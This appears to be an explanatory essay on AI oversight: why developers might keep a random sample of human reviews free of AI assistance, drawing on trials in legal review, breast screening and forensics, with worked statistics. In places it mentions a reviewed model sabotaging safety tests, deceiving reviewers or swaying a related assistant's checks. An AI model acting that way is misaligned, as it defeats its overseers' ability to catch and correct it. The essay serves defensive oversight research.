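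Reviewers who practise without learning the right answers may just be practising the assistant's mistakes. Feedback could break this habit if the answers don't come from the assistant or a related model. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss a diagnostic experiment in which people's later unaided accuracy depended partly on whether they had received feedback on each case. They caution that the feedback may only have made people more likely to give one particular answer, without making them better at telling cases apart.

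Unassisted practice also can't correct a reviewer's belief that a monitor will catch what they miss. Someone who learned the job with an assistant has no earlier unassisted skill to restore, so they need training from the start. Nobody appears to have tested regular unassisted practice on people who review AI models, so a developer that adopts it would have to check whether it helps its reviewers catch more of a model's mistakes.

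## When an unaided reviewer adds more than an assisted one

People working without AI are slower and often less accurate than people with an assistant. A developer that insists on unassisted review could therefore miss flaws that assisted reviewers would have caught, and end up with a less safe model. In the Anthropic trial, the analysts who chose to work without AI made serious mistakes more often than those who used the agent. A randomised trial of legal review gives better evidence that assistance helps.

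### Fewer errors in court files

When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant never responds, the company can ask for a default judgment, which a court grants without hearing the other side. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 default judgments the court had granted. They found defects that should have prevented the judgment in 4% of cases and inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount in 10%.

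They then built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and links its reasons to quotations in the original documents. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students had the assistant.

Assisted students judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those working alone, and took 26% less time. They made 62% fewer errors about how much was owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. They worked 24% to 34% faster on the five requirements with a clear time saving.

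The published rates are enough to reconstruct the number of errors across all seven requirements in the trial:

| | Working alone | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Missed defects, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| False alarms, out of 1,339 requirements that were met | 145 | 77 |
| All errors | 167 | 91 |

Of the 76 errors that assistance removed, 68 were false alarms. The other eight were missed defects, and six of those came from a single requirement, so the trial provides little evidence of how much assistance helps people find defects in general.

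Unassisted review may be worse in a real court than it was here. The students had a checklist and more than twice the usual time. The court's own staff had rejected none of 92 sampled requests, although Worledge and colleagues found major defects in six of them.

Assisted students added little to what the AI could do alone. The AI's average accuracy was about 93%, one percentage point below theirs, and Worledge and colleagues couldn't establish that the difference was more than chance. When the AI was wrong, assisted students corrected most of its mistakes, but unaided students judged slightly more of those items correctly. The trial lasted one session, and reliance on the assistant could grow over months of use. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

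### The only check or a second check

The court's reviewer may be the only person who examines a request before the judge grants it, so overall accuracy matters most. A safety reviewer, by contrast, often examines an item that an AI monitor or grader has already checked. If the developer investigates everything the AI flags, the reviewer's contribution is to find the flaws the AI missed.

Suppose an AI misses 20% of flaws. An assisted reviewer misses 25% of all flaws, but 80% of those the AI missed. An unaided reviewer misses 45% of all flaws, but only 60% of those the AI missed. For every 1,000 flaws, the results are:

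| | Assisted reviewer | Unaided reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among the 800 flaws the AI caught | 90 | 330 |
| Misses among the 200 flaws the AI missed | 160 | 120 |
| Flaws that escape if the reviewer is the only check | 250 (25%) | 450 (45%) |
| Flaws that escape both the AI and the reviewer | 160 (16%) | 120 (12%) |

The unaided reviewer is much worse as the only check but better as a second one. The calculation for a second check is:

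share of flaws that escape both = AI's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate on flaws the AI missed

This formula doesn't include the reviewer's overall miss rate. The numbers are illustrative, but the 60% and 80% are close to Shi and colleagues' results, in which raters shared 63% of Sonnet's errors without its suggestions and 79% with them.

The unaided reviewer's advantage depends on the developer following up every item that either the AI or the reviewer flags. If the reviewer's verdict replaces the AI's, the unaided reviewer lets 450 flaws through, including 330 that the AI had found. Even the assisted reviewer would then do worse than the AI alone, which lets 200 through.

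If the developer follows up every flag, an unaided reviewer also gives it more false alarms to investigate. In the court trial, unaided students wrongly rejected about 11% of the requirements a case had met, compared with about 6% for assisted students. If reviewers made false alarms at those rates on 9,000 sound items that the AI had passed, the unaided reviewer would raise 990 and the assisted reviewer 540. With the unaided reviewer, the developer would catch 40 more flaws but investigate 450 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra flaw. At 20 minutes per false alarm, that would take nearly four hours for each extra flaw.

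That is little extra work if it reveals that a model sabotaged a safety test, but a lot if it only catches a slightly unhelpful answer. But serious flaws may also be rare. With only 100 flaws and the same 9,000 sound items, the developer would investigate more than 110 extra false alarms for each extra flaw found. Asking the same AI to check the flagged items would take less work, but it has already passed all of them, so reviewers might drop the real flaws along with the false alarms.

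Unaided reviewers also review fewer items. If assistance saves 26% of the time, as in the court trial, an unaided reviewer covers about 74% as many items in the same hours. In the example, they would catch about 59 of the flaws the AI missed instead of 80, which is still more than the assisted reviewer's 40. The advantage would disappear if working alone took twice as long as working with assistance.

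### Where people still know more than the models

To catch what an AI missed, an unaided reviewer needs knowledge or observations that the AI lacked. Early results on *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise models more capable than themselves, suggested that people could catch such misses fairly easily. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who questioned an imperfect model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people working without it.

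Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggest a less encouraging explanation for part of that success, which is that people used their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. On factual questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. The gap was larger in a replication (3.6 and 5.8). If careful questioning had exposed the model's mistakes, longer conversations should have led to more right answers.

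This evidence is indirect, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear on reading-comprehension questions, where people with a model also did better than the model alone. But if the explanation is right, the advantage came from facts that people knew and the model lacked, and it would shrink as models gained more knowledge.

Recchia and colleagues tested people on law, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language), subjects most of them knew little about. In their first study, 192 people answered four questions with two options each, and an AI model's initial answer was right on three. People were right on about 55% of questions before consulting the model and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%. Showing them the model's arguments for both options didn't improve overall accuracy, although in an exploratory analysis it helped when the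 model was wrong.

In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had drawn out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

Their second study gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone was right on 75%. After their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong.

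Another ten people saw no AI output and used only web search. They averaged 73%, so seeing GPT-4's answer apparently gave the others little or no advantage. This is only suggestive, because the group was small and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Because individual scores varied so much, a developer would want to test reviewers without AI before relying on them as a separate check.

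The models in these studies date from 2023, and current ones know far more. People may still know things that models don't because they aren't written down, such as what a test was supposed to measure or why a team abandoned an earlier version. People may also have better judgment about research, which *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested in August.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments and asked experienced safety researchers to review them and score them from 1 to 5. Four reviewers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals where the reviewers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

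The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Baig and colleagues calculated the human estimate by taking a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair and checking which proposal scored higher. On the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

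Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this judgment task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. But with 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

The gap between people and models also needs careful interpretation, because the test measures agreement with experts, and nobody has run the proposals to find out which would have worked. The test also includes only cases where the experts felt sure. Before discussion and filtering, estimated agreement between researchers was just 53%, so one person's first opinion of a proposal may be a weak check. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the researchers also posted *TASTE*, doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

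*TASTE* didn't test people with an assistant. But if a model's preferences between proposals are close to chance, showing them to reviewers would add little accuracy and could still make the reviewers agree for no good reason. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, and Fable 5 already scored 69% on pairs that answered different research questions, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison with each new assistant.

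### When nobody can judge the item alone

Some material is too long or too difficult for anyone to review unaided. Nobody can read a month of logs from thousands of agents, and few people can check a long machine-written proof in an unfamiliar field. A reviewer who can only guess will catch the AI's mistakes only by chance and will raise many false alarms.

Ghanem argues that other tools can often supply the independence an unaided reviewer would provide. In the final of a 2025 US government competition, automated systems searched software for planted security flaws with no human help. They found 54 of 63 and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. They also discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. Requiring a person to review every step would have slowed the systems considerably for little benefit, because tests could show whether a repair worked.

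Each substitute has its own gaps:

- **Tests and code analysers** don't share a language model's assumptions about what normal code looks like. But they detect only the faults their designers planned for, and tests that the reviewed model wrote may repeat its misunderstanding of the task.
- **Formal proofs** can establish that a program meets its specification. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel, still depends on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the code that starts the system.
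- **Different models** help most when their errors really do differ, and a different company's name is weak evidence of that. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs by nine models, at least 62% of which had security weaknesses. The models made broadly the same kinds of mistake.

These tools suit software better than they suit many alignment questions. A test can show whether an agent deleted a file, but not whether its explanation to the user was misleading. For questions like that, a different model may be the only substitute for a person, and the developer has to measure how much the different model's errors overlap with those of the reviewed model.

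Ghanem thinks three jobs remain for people even when the tools are good. People decide what a system should do, because a tool can check a requirement but has no authority to choose it. They answer for the consequences, since current law assigns that responsibility to people and organisations. They also keep the power to stop the system from outside, because an attacker who has compromised a shared model may have compromised every check that uses it. An automatic alarm could trigger the stop, but someone has to choose its threshold and decide whether to trust it.

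None of these jobs requires a person to approve every action, and holding one doesn't make a person's judgment independent. For example, a manager could formally decide what counts as sabotage by signing a definition that the model under review drafted. Ghanem presents the three jobs as design arguments without experimental support, and the legal one would change if the law did.

### Choosing which reviews to keep unassisted

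A developer can start by ruling out reviews where unassisted judgment adds little. If a reliable test can answer the question, running it is cheaper and probably more independent than asking a person. If skilled people can't judge the item in the time available, working without AI won't make their verdict useful. If the reviewer is the only check, the developer should normally choose assisted or unassisted review according to which misses fewer serious flaws overall.

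Among the remaining reviews, the best candidates for human-only review are those where unaided people catch more of the AI's misses than assisted people do. The developer can measure this on items with known flaws, while also counting false alarms and hours spent. Ghanem's criteria for security work help decide how much an extra catch is worth. He gives people more control when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, when no independent check exists, and when an adversary could influence what the AI sees. In alignment work, the adversary could be the model under review, particularly if the assistant is a closely related model that might respond to the same misleading text.

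The table applies these criteria to some typical reviews.

| Review | Can a person judge it alone? | Other independent check | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether code passes a fixed requirement | Yes, slowly | Tests, sometimes proofs | Automated check |
| Facts in routine answers | Usually | Original sources | Assisted |
| Short transcripts that an AI monitor has passed | Yes | None | Unassisted |
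| What counts as sabotage, and how much is acceptable | Yes | None | Unassisted |
| Which safety research to pursue | With difficulty | None | Unassisted, then discussion among people |
| A month of an agent's logs | No | Different models, for some faults | Assisted |

A review that fails one criterion can sometimes pass it if its scope is narrowed. No one can read a month of logs, but a person can read a 20-minute stretch and decide unaided whether the agent broke a rule, though that verdict covers only the stretch they read.

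The amount of human review a developer needs also depends on how well it can tell which of an AI's answers are likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on questions about patients' medical records, with a rule for sending some answers to a clinician. Two systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76% for the combined system, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%. A developer that replaces a model with an equally accurate one may therefore need to change how many cases it sends to people, and measure again which of the new model's mistakes they catch.

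## Running a sample of reviews without AI

To measure which of a model's mistakes people catch, a developer needs to compare reviews that AI hasn't influenced with AI-assisted ones. The uninfluenced reviews come from an *unassisted sample*, a randomly chosen share of items that people review without AI. The steps below are in chronological order. In the running example, an AI grader has marked each test transcript as a violation or not, and reviewers normally check the transcript with an assistant that displays the grader's verdict. The grader is the reviewed model because people are checking its verdicts.

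### Choosing items, materials and tools

The developer first draws items at random from everything the tests produced, before any AI filter ranks or removes them, so that AI doesn't determine what people look at. In the earlier example, a filter left 9,800 transcripts unread. If 400 of those were failures, a random sample of 100 would include at least one with 98% probability, but if only 40 were, the probability would be 34%. The sample can also miss failures if the list it is drawn from is incomplete, for instance because software discarded runs that crashed. The developer can avoid this by drawing from the log of runs started instead of the saved transcripts.

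For the sample reviewed without AI, reviewers get the full transcript, the test instructions, and criteria that people wrote without an AI draft. They no longer depend on an AI's account of what happened or what matters, but the work is harder. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people are bad at giving a long answer one score against a complex rubric, and that the task is tedious enough for them to disengage. Narrow questions such as "Did the agent delete a file without permission?" are easier to answer consistently than broad ones such as "How safe was this, from 1 to 10?"

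The workspace also has to be free of AI, which takes more than blocking chatbots. Search engines may put a generated answer above the results, text editors complete sentences, and document viewers offer to summarise the file. Any of these can give a reviewer an unrequested opinion about the item. Reviewers still need to look things up, so the workspace should include a search tool that returns only original documents. A software update can switch an AI feature back on, so someone has to test the workspace regularly. The workspace can't stop a reviewer from using AI on a phone, so the developer still needs a way to estimate undisclosed use.

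### Recording the verdict

Each reviewer records a verdict, reasons and confidence before discussing the item with anyone, because a colleague who has seen the AI's answer could pass it on. The system then locks the record. Shi and colleagues recorded confidence on a five-point scale, along with the time each item took. Reviewers should write the reasons themselves. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of people auditing generative AI with the help of AI agents, found that auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. Recording verdicts before discussion fails if reviewers give safe answers because they expect to discuss them later, so the form should let them answer "can't tell".

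A reviewer may have already seen the item, perhaps in an AI summary posted after an incident. Reviewers therefore declare any AI output they have seen about the item, and the developer counts those reviews as assisted. The developer should then give the item to another reviewer instead of dropping it, because transcripts people have already discussed are probably among the most serious. Declarations will be incomplete if reviewers forget or fear a penalty. They also can't capture habits that a reviewer picked up from an assistant on other items.

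### Comparing the two kinds of review

The developer randomly assigns reviewers to work with or without the assistant, and both groups review the same items. Differences in item difficulty therefore can't explain the result, and because each person reviews an item only once, nobody remembers an earlier verdict.

The assisted group needs the same AI help that reviewers get in their everyday work. *Human-AI Complementarity* found no clear over-reliance when reviewers saw evidence without a verdict, so a developer that tested only this kind of help would probably find a small gap between the assisted and unassisted groups. The developer would learn little from that result about reviewers who normally see a verdict.

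The comparison should count the errors that AI assistance prevents as well as those it causes. In their trial using court files, Worledge and colleagues counted cases where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation and unaided reviewers got the answer right. They also counted cases where a correct recommendation led assisted reviewers to the right answer and unaided reviewers got it wrong.

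If the two reviewers disagree with each other or with the grader, the item goes to an adjudicator who doesn't know which reviewer had the assistant. This keeps the adjudicator from favouring or distrusting a verdict because of its source. The adjudicator works without AI and forms a view from the transcript before reading either reviewer's reasons. Blinding can fail if the assisted reviewer repeats the assistant's wording, as some analysts did in the Anthropic trial.

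Adjudicating only disagreements also leaves out the mistakes that everyone shares. Suppose the grader makes 125 mistakes, and unassisted reviewers correct 37% of them while assisted reviewers independently correct 21%. About half of the mistakes, 62, will be missed by both reviewers and never reach the adjudicator. The measured correction rates will then be about 74% and 42%, twice the true rates.

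The developer can still test whether the two groups differ, because that test uses only the mistakes that one reviewer caught and the other missed. The unassisted reviewer would have caught about 37 of these mistakes and the assisted reviewer 17. To estimate the true rates, the developer also has to send the adjudicator a random share of the items on which everyone agreed.

### Deciding in advance what to do about a gap

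Before anyone sees the results, the developer should decide how large a gap triggers action. Otherwise the people who want to release the model, or an agent advising them, can find a reason to accept the gap they got. Ghanem lets an accountable owner, a named person outside the team that builds the models, set the acceptable level, but requires that person to base the decision on a measurement. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action.

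For example, the developer might commit to hiding the grader's verdict from reviewers if unassisted reviewers correct at least 10 percentage points more of the grader's mistakes than assisted reviewers do. It could separately commit to delaying a release if the sample contains a serious failure that both the grader and the assisted reviewer missed, because even one such failure is worth investigating when the overall gap is small.

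A rule like this can fail because the sample is too small. With 600 random items and a grader that errs on 5% of them, only about 30 items would test whether people correct its mistakes. A real fall in the correction rate from 37% to 21% would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time, so a developer who took a non-significant result to mean no change would usually miss it.

### How many items the sample needs

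The fall from 37% to 21% is roughly what Shi and colleagues found with both of their assistants. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If p₁ and p₂ are the two correction rates and p̄ is their average, the number of model mistakes needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

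The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.37 and 0.21, the top of the fraction is about 3.20 and the bottom is 0.0256, so n is about 125. If the model errs on 5% of items, the developer needs 125 / 0.05, or 2,500, random items per group. The table gives the number for other cases.

| Fall in correction rate | Model mistakes per group | Random items if the model errs on 20% | On 5% | On 1% |
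|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% to 17% | 76 | 380 | 1,520 | 7,600 |
| 37% to 21% | 125 | 625 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| 37% to 27% | 340 | 1,700 | 6,800 | 34,000 |

A better model therefore makes the sample much more expensive, because people have to read more correct verdicts to find each mistake.

Both groups can review the same 2,500 items, which makes 5,000 reviews. Sharing items can also reduce the number of mistakes needed, since some mistakes are easy for everyone to catch and others are hard. If 30% of the mistakes are caught by exactly one of the two reviewers, instead of the 42% expected when their catches are unrelated, about 90 mistakes are enough.

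Other features of real reviews push the number up:

- Shi and colleagues' rates come from majority votes among three people. For individual raters using Sonnet's suggestions, the fall was 12.6 points, which would take about 210 mistakes to detect from the same starting rate.
- If a fifth of the supposedly unassisted reviews are really assisted, the measured rate falls from 37% to about 34%. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 190 mistakes, or 3,800 random items.
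- One person's verdicts tend to resemble one another. With 25 reviewers per group, each reading 100 items, even a slight resemblance (a correlation of 0.05) raises the 125 to about 150. Spreading the work over more people reduces this problem.

### Seeded errors

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that the developer places among the items to see whether reviewers catch it. In this comparison, it would be a transcript that contains a violation, paired with a grader's verdict of "no violation". The developer could mix 125 seeded errors with 375 sound items and get as many mistakes in 500 items as it would in a random draw of 2,500. It would also avoid most of the adjudication, because it knows the right answers in advance.

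But reviewers may look harder when they find violations in one in four transcripts than when they find them in one in twenty. Keeping violations at their usual 5% would require 2,375 transcripts without violations, so the developer would lose most of the saving in reading time.

Seeded errors give misleading results if they don't resemble real ones. In the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, people caught most of the obvious errors but missed most of those that depended on the reporting rules. If a developer seeded only obvious errors, reviewers with and without the assistant would catch nearly all of them, and the gap between the groups would disappear even if the assistant was making reviewers miss subtle violations.

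The test is also less reliable if the reviewed model, or a closely related one, writes the errors. A model asked to write a flawed transcript will probably include a flaw it can detect. A related assistant would then flag that flaw, and the assisted reviewers would score well, but the test would leave out the flaws that neither system can detect.

The best source of flawed test items is probably real mistakes that the grader made and someone later discovered, although this leaves out mistakes nobody has found. People can write others from accounts of past incidents. Ghanem calls for sound items that match the flawed ones, so that reviewers can't spot the test by its format. He recommends keeping the set secret and replacing it regularly, because an adversary who learns the items can prepare for them. A model could also learn them if they entered its training data.

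The developer can also read more of the items where the model is unsure. The AI checker in *Human-AI Complementarity* was wrong on about 40% of its low-confidence sentences, so about 320 of them would contain 125 mistakes. But models also make confident mistakes, so every item still needs a known chance of selection, which lets the developer weight the results correctly.

### Correcting a large set of AI labels with a small human one

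Developers can also use unassisted reviews to correct for errors in AI labels that people never check. An AI labels a large set of items, people label a small part of it, and a statistical method uses the differences between the two sets of labels to correct the overall result. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two such methods, *prediction-powered inference* and *design-based supervised learning*. The second relies on human labels for items drawn with known probabilities.

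*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the basic formula for prediction-powered inference:

corrected rate = AI's rate in the large set − average of (AI label − human label) in the small set

Each label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The method works even with a poor AI labeller, as long as the human labels are right. If reviewers copy some of their labels from the AI, the differences between human and AI labels shrink, and so does the correction.

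Suppose the AI flags violations in 5% of 100,000 transcripts, but the true rate is 9% because the AI misses violations in 5% of all transcripts and wrongly flags 1%. Reviewers label a random sample of 1,000 transcripts. The table compares accurate, independent reviewers with reviewers who copy the AI's label on a random 40% of the sample.

| | Independent labels | 40% copied from the AI |
|---|---|---|
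| AI's violation rate | 5% | 5% |
| Violation rate in the human labels | 9% | 7.4% |
| Correction | +4 points | +2.4 points |
| Corrected rate | 9% | 7.4% |
| 95% interval | 7.5% to 10.5% | 6.2% to 8.6% |

With copied labels, the interval is narrower and excludes the true rate, because the method treats agreement between people and the AI as evidence that the AI is accurate. If people copied every label, the correction would be zero.

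The correction can matter a lot in practice. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) applied this family of methods to about 55,000 human comparisons between models' answers, and GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68% of them. If the people had seen GPT-5.2's choice first, agreement might have been much higher without GPT-5.2 being any better, as happened with GPT-4 in Schroeder and colleagues' labelling experiment.

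Some developers also feed people's corrections back to an AI judge as examples to learn from. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* points out that reviewers anchored by the judge's scores pass its bias back to it in their corrections.

Human labels made without AI don't correct every error in AI labels if the developer uses them only to estimate an average error rate. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that AI labels of online conversations introduced patterns of their own, such as an apparent link between addressing someone as "you" and escalation. Checking agreement with human labels didn't reveal these patterns, and correcting for the AI's measured error rates didn't remove them. The paper recommends choosing the human sample so that it covers the groups being compared. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a model misbehaves more in long conversations needs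 enough unassisted reviews of both long and short ones.

### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening has used a similar arrangement. European guidelines recommend that two people read each mammogram, and some programmes hide the first reader's opinion from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covered 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres, where a third reader or a group settled disagreements. For about a third of the women, the second reader worked without seeing the first reader's opinion.

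Among women attending their first screening, when the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that opinion and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw no need for a recall, hiding the opinion made no difference. Second readers seem to have copied some recalls but not the all-clears, and each copied recall bypassed the people who would have settled a disagreement.

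Screening produced slightly fewer false alarms when the second reader could not see the first reader's opinion. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader worked blind, compared with 20.6% otherwise. The share of cancers that screening found was almost identical, at 82.4% and 82.6%. Centres chose whether second readers worked blind, so these differences may have other causes. First readers, who could never see the second opinion, also recalled fewer women when the second reader worked blind.

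A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues discuss found a larger benefit. Screening detected 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision and 76% when they could, but blind reading also led to more healthy women being recalled. The Dutch programme recalled every woman on whom the readers disagreed, while the English one asked someone to decide whether to recall her. A developer faces the same choice, since following up every disagreement catches more failures but takes more work.

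Blinding is also easy to get wrong. English screening software replaces the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered", but the second reader could find that opinion in the paper notes. In another Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, second readers tried not to look at the first opinion, because full blinding would have been too complex.

This evidence doesn't apply directly to reviewing AI. The readers were hiding opinions from human colleagues, and people may defer more or less to a model than to a colleague. Readers in England examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, all in a standard format, while a safety reviewer may see a new kind of test every month. Screening programmes also find out later which readings were right, from biopsies and from cancers that appear within three years, whereas a developer may never learn whether a model's explanation was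 deceptive.

### Evidence before suspects in forensic laboratories

Forensic scientists use a related procedure, *linear sequential unmasking*, when an examiner needs information that could bias them. The examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene before seeing anything from the suspect. *Biased and Biasing* links the FBI's use of it to the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom the bureau wrongly identified from a fingerprint. An official investigation found circular reasoning in that identification, and the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly in response.

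A later version of the procedure also sets the order in which examiners see other information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that they start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A safety reviewer could similarly read the transcript and test instructions first, record a verdict, and only then learn about earlier incidents. The reviewer could see the monitor's score and the result the team hopes for last, or not at all.

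Good evidence shows that context changes experts' judgments. In an experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Context can also make one piece of evidence depend on another when the two should be separate. According to *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence*, knowing a DNA result can affect a fingerprint examiner's conclusion, so a court may count the DNA result twice.

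These experiments are better evidence for the problem than for the remedy, because they don't measure how much staged release reduces errors in real cases. Some forensic scientists object that context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model in reply. In the model, irrelevant information that makes examiners more willing to declare a match can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

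The objection is stronger in alignment work. A fingerprint examiner can compare two prints without knowing about the crime, but a reviewer can't tell whether an agent broke a rule without knowing the rule and what the user had allowed. Developers would have to decide what context reviewers need for each kind of test, and withholding too much would make the unassisted verdicts worse.

### What developers and evaluators have published

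No AI developer or outside evaluator appears to have published a protocol of this kind as of early December 2026. They may use one internally. The nearest published documents cover other parts of the problem:

- OpenAI's early guidelines for safety cases cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. An unassisted sample would fit naturally among the operational practices.
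- OpenAI's protocols for outside assessors include a secure on-site environment, which could serve as an AI-free workspace. None of their headings mentions assessors' own use of AI.
- Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on the review process before internal deployment and another containing Claude's review of the risk assessment. Its section headings on misalignment don't mention unassisted human review.
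- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, set out the terms of their work for the evaluator METR. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. The statement of scope and access doesn't cover whether the reviewers used AI.

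Reviews could easily disclose which AI tools the reviewers used and whether any reviewer reached a verdict before seeing AI output.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make the closest proposal in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it, as in a thesis defence. Those people could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer the questions. If they couldn't show that they had understood the work when they approved it, the developer would pause any release that depended on it.

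Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance would take 90 audits. Both numbers are much smaller than the 2,500 for the correction-rate comparison because finding a single failure takes a smaller sample than measuring a difference between two groups.

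Comprehension audits test whether staff understand work they have already accepted, often with an AI's help. Someone could pass by explaining very well a conclusion that an agent led them to, so the audits couldn't replace a sample of reviews done without AI. But the two could share staff, random selection and rules about what happens after a failure. Bodkin and colleagues write that they know of no published assurance regime for frontier AI that requires evidence of human understanding for development to continue.

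### Staff, rotation and cost

Reviews without AI require people who can do the task unaided, and such people may become harder to find. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Ghanem suggests periodically testing what share of deliberately planted errors reviewers catch unaided, and comparing the time they take with the time they have. He would also compare how often reviewers override a machine with its known error rate, because someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't really reviewing it.

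Rotating reviewers between the assisted and unassisted groups helps separate the effect of the assistant from differences in skill. But reviewers who come straight from assisted work may still apply the assistant's standards, so a developer may want a few reviewers who work mostly without AI. Adjudicators should rotate too, since they can learn to recognise a colleague's style.

If each unassisted review takes 20 minutes, the 2,500 reviews would take roughly 830 hours. At the court trial's false-alarm rates, about 450 items would also need an adjudicator, adding 150 hours at the same speed. If the assisted reviews would have happened anyway, the extra work comes to nearly 1,000 hours, or about seven months of one person's time. For simple labels, crowdworkers are much cheaper. Shi and colleagues paid $15 for a session of about an hour, so 830 hours at that rate would cost about $12,500.

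Developers could reduce the cost by running a seeded test of 500 items every few months and the full random sample less often, or after a major model change. They could also sample less where the gap has stayed small. Breast screening programmes face similar pressure to reduce costs. *Screening mammography* (von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues, 2018) calls double reading an economic burden and examines whether one reader might be enough for women with low breast density, in whom screening misses fewer cancers.
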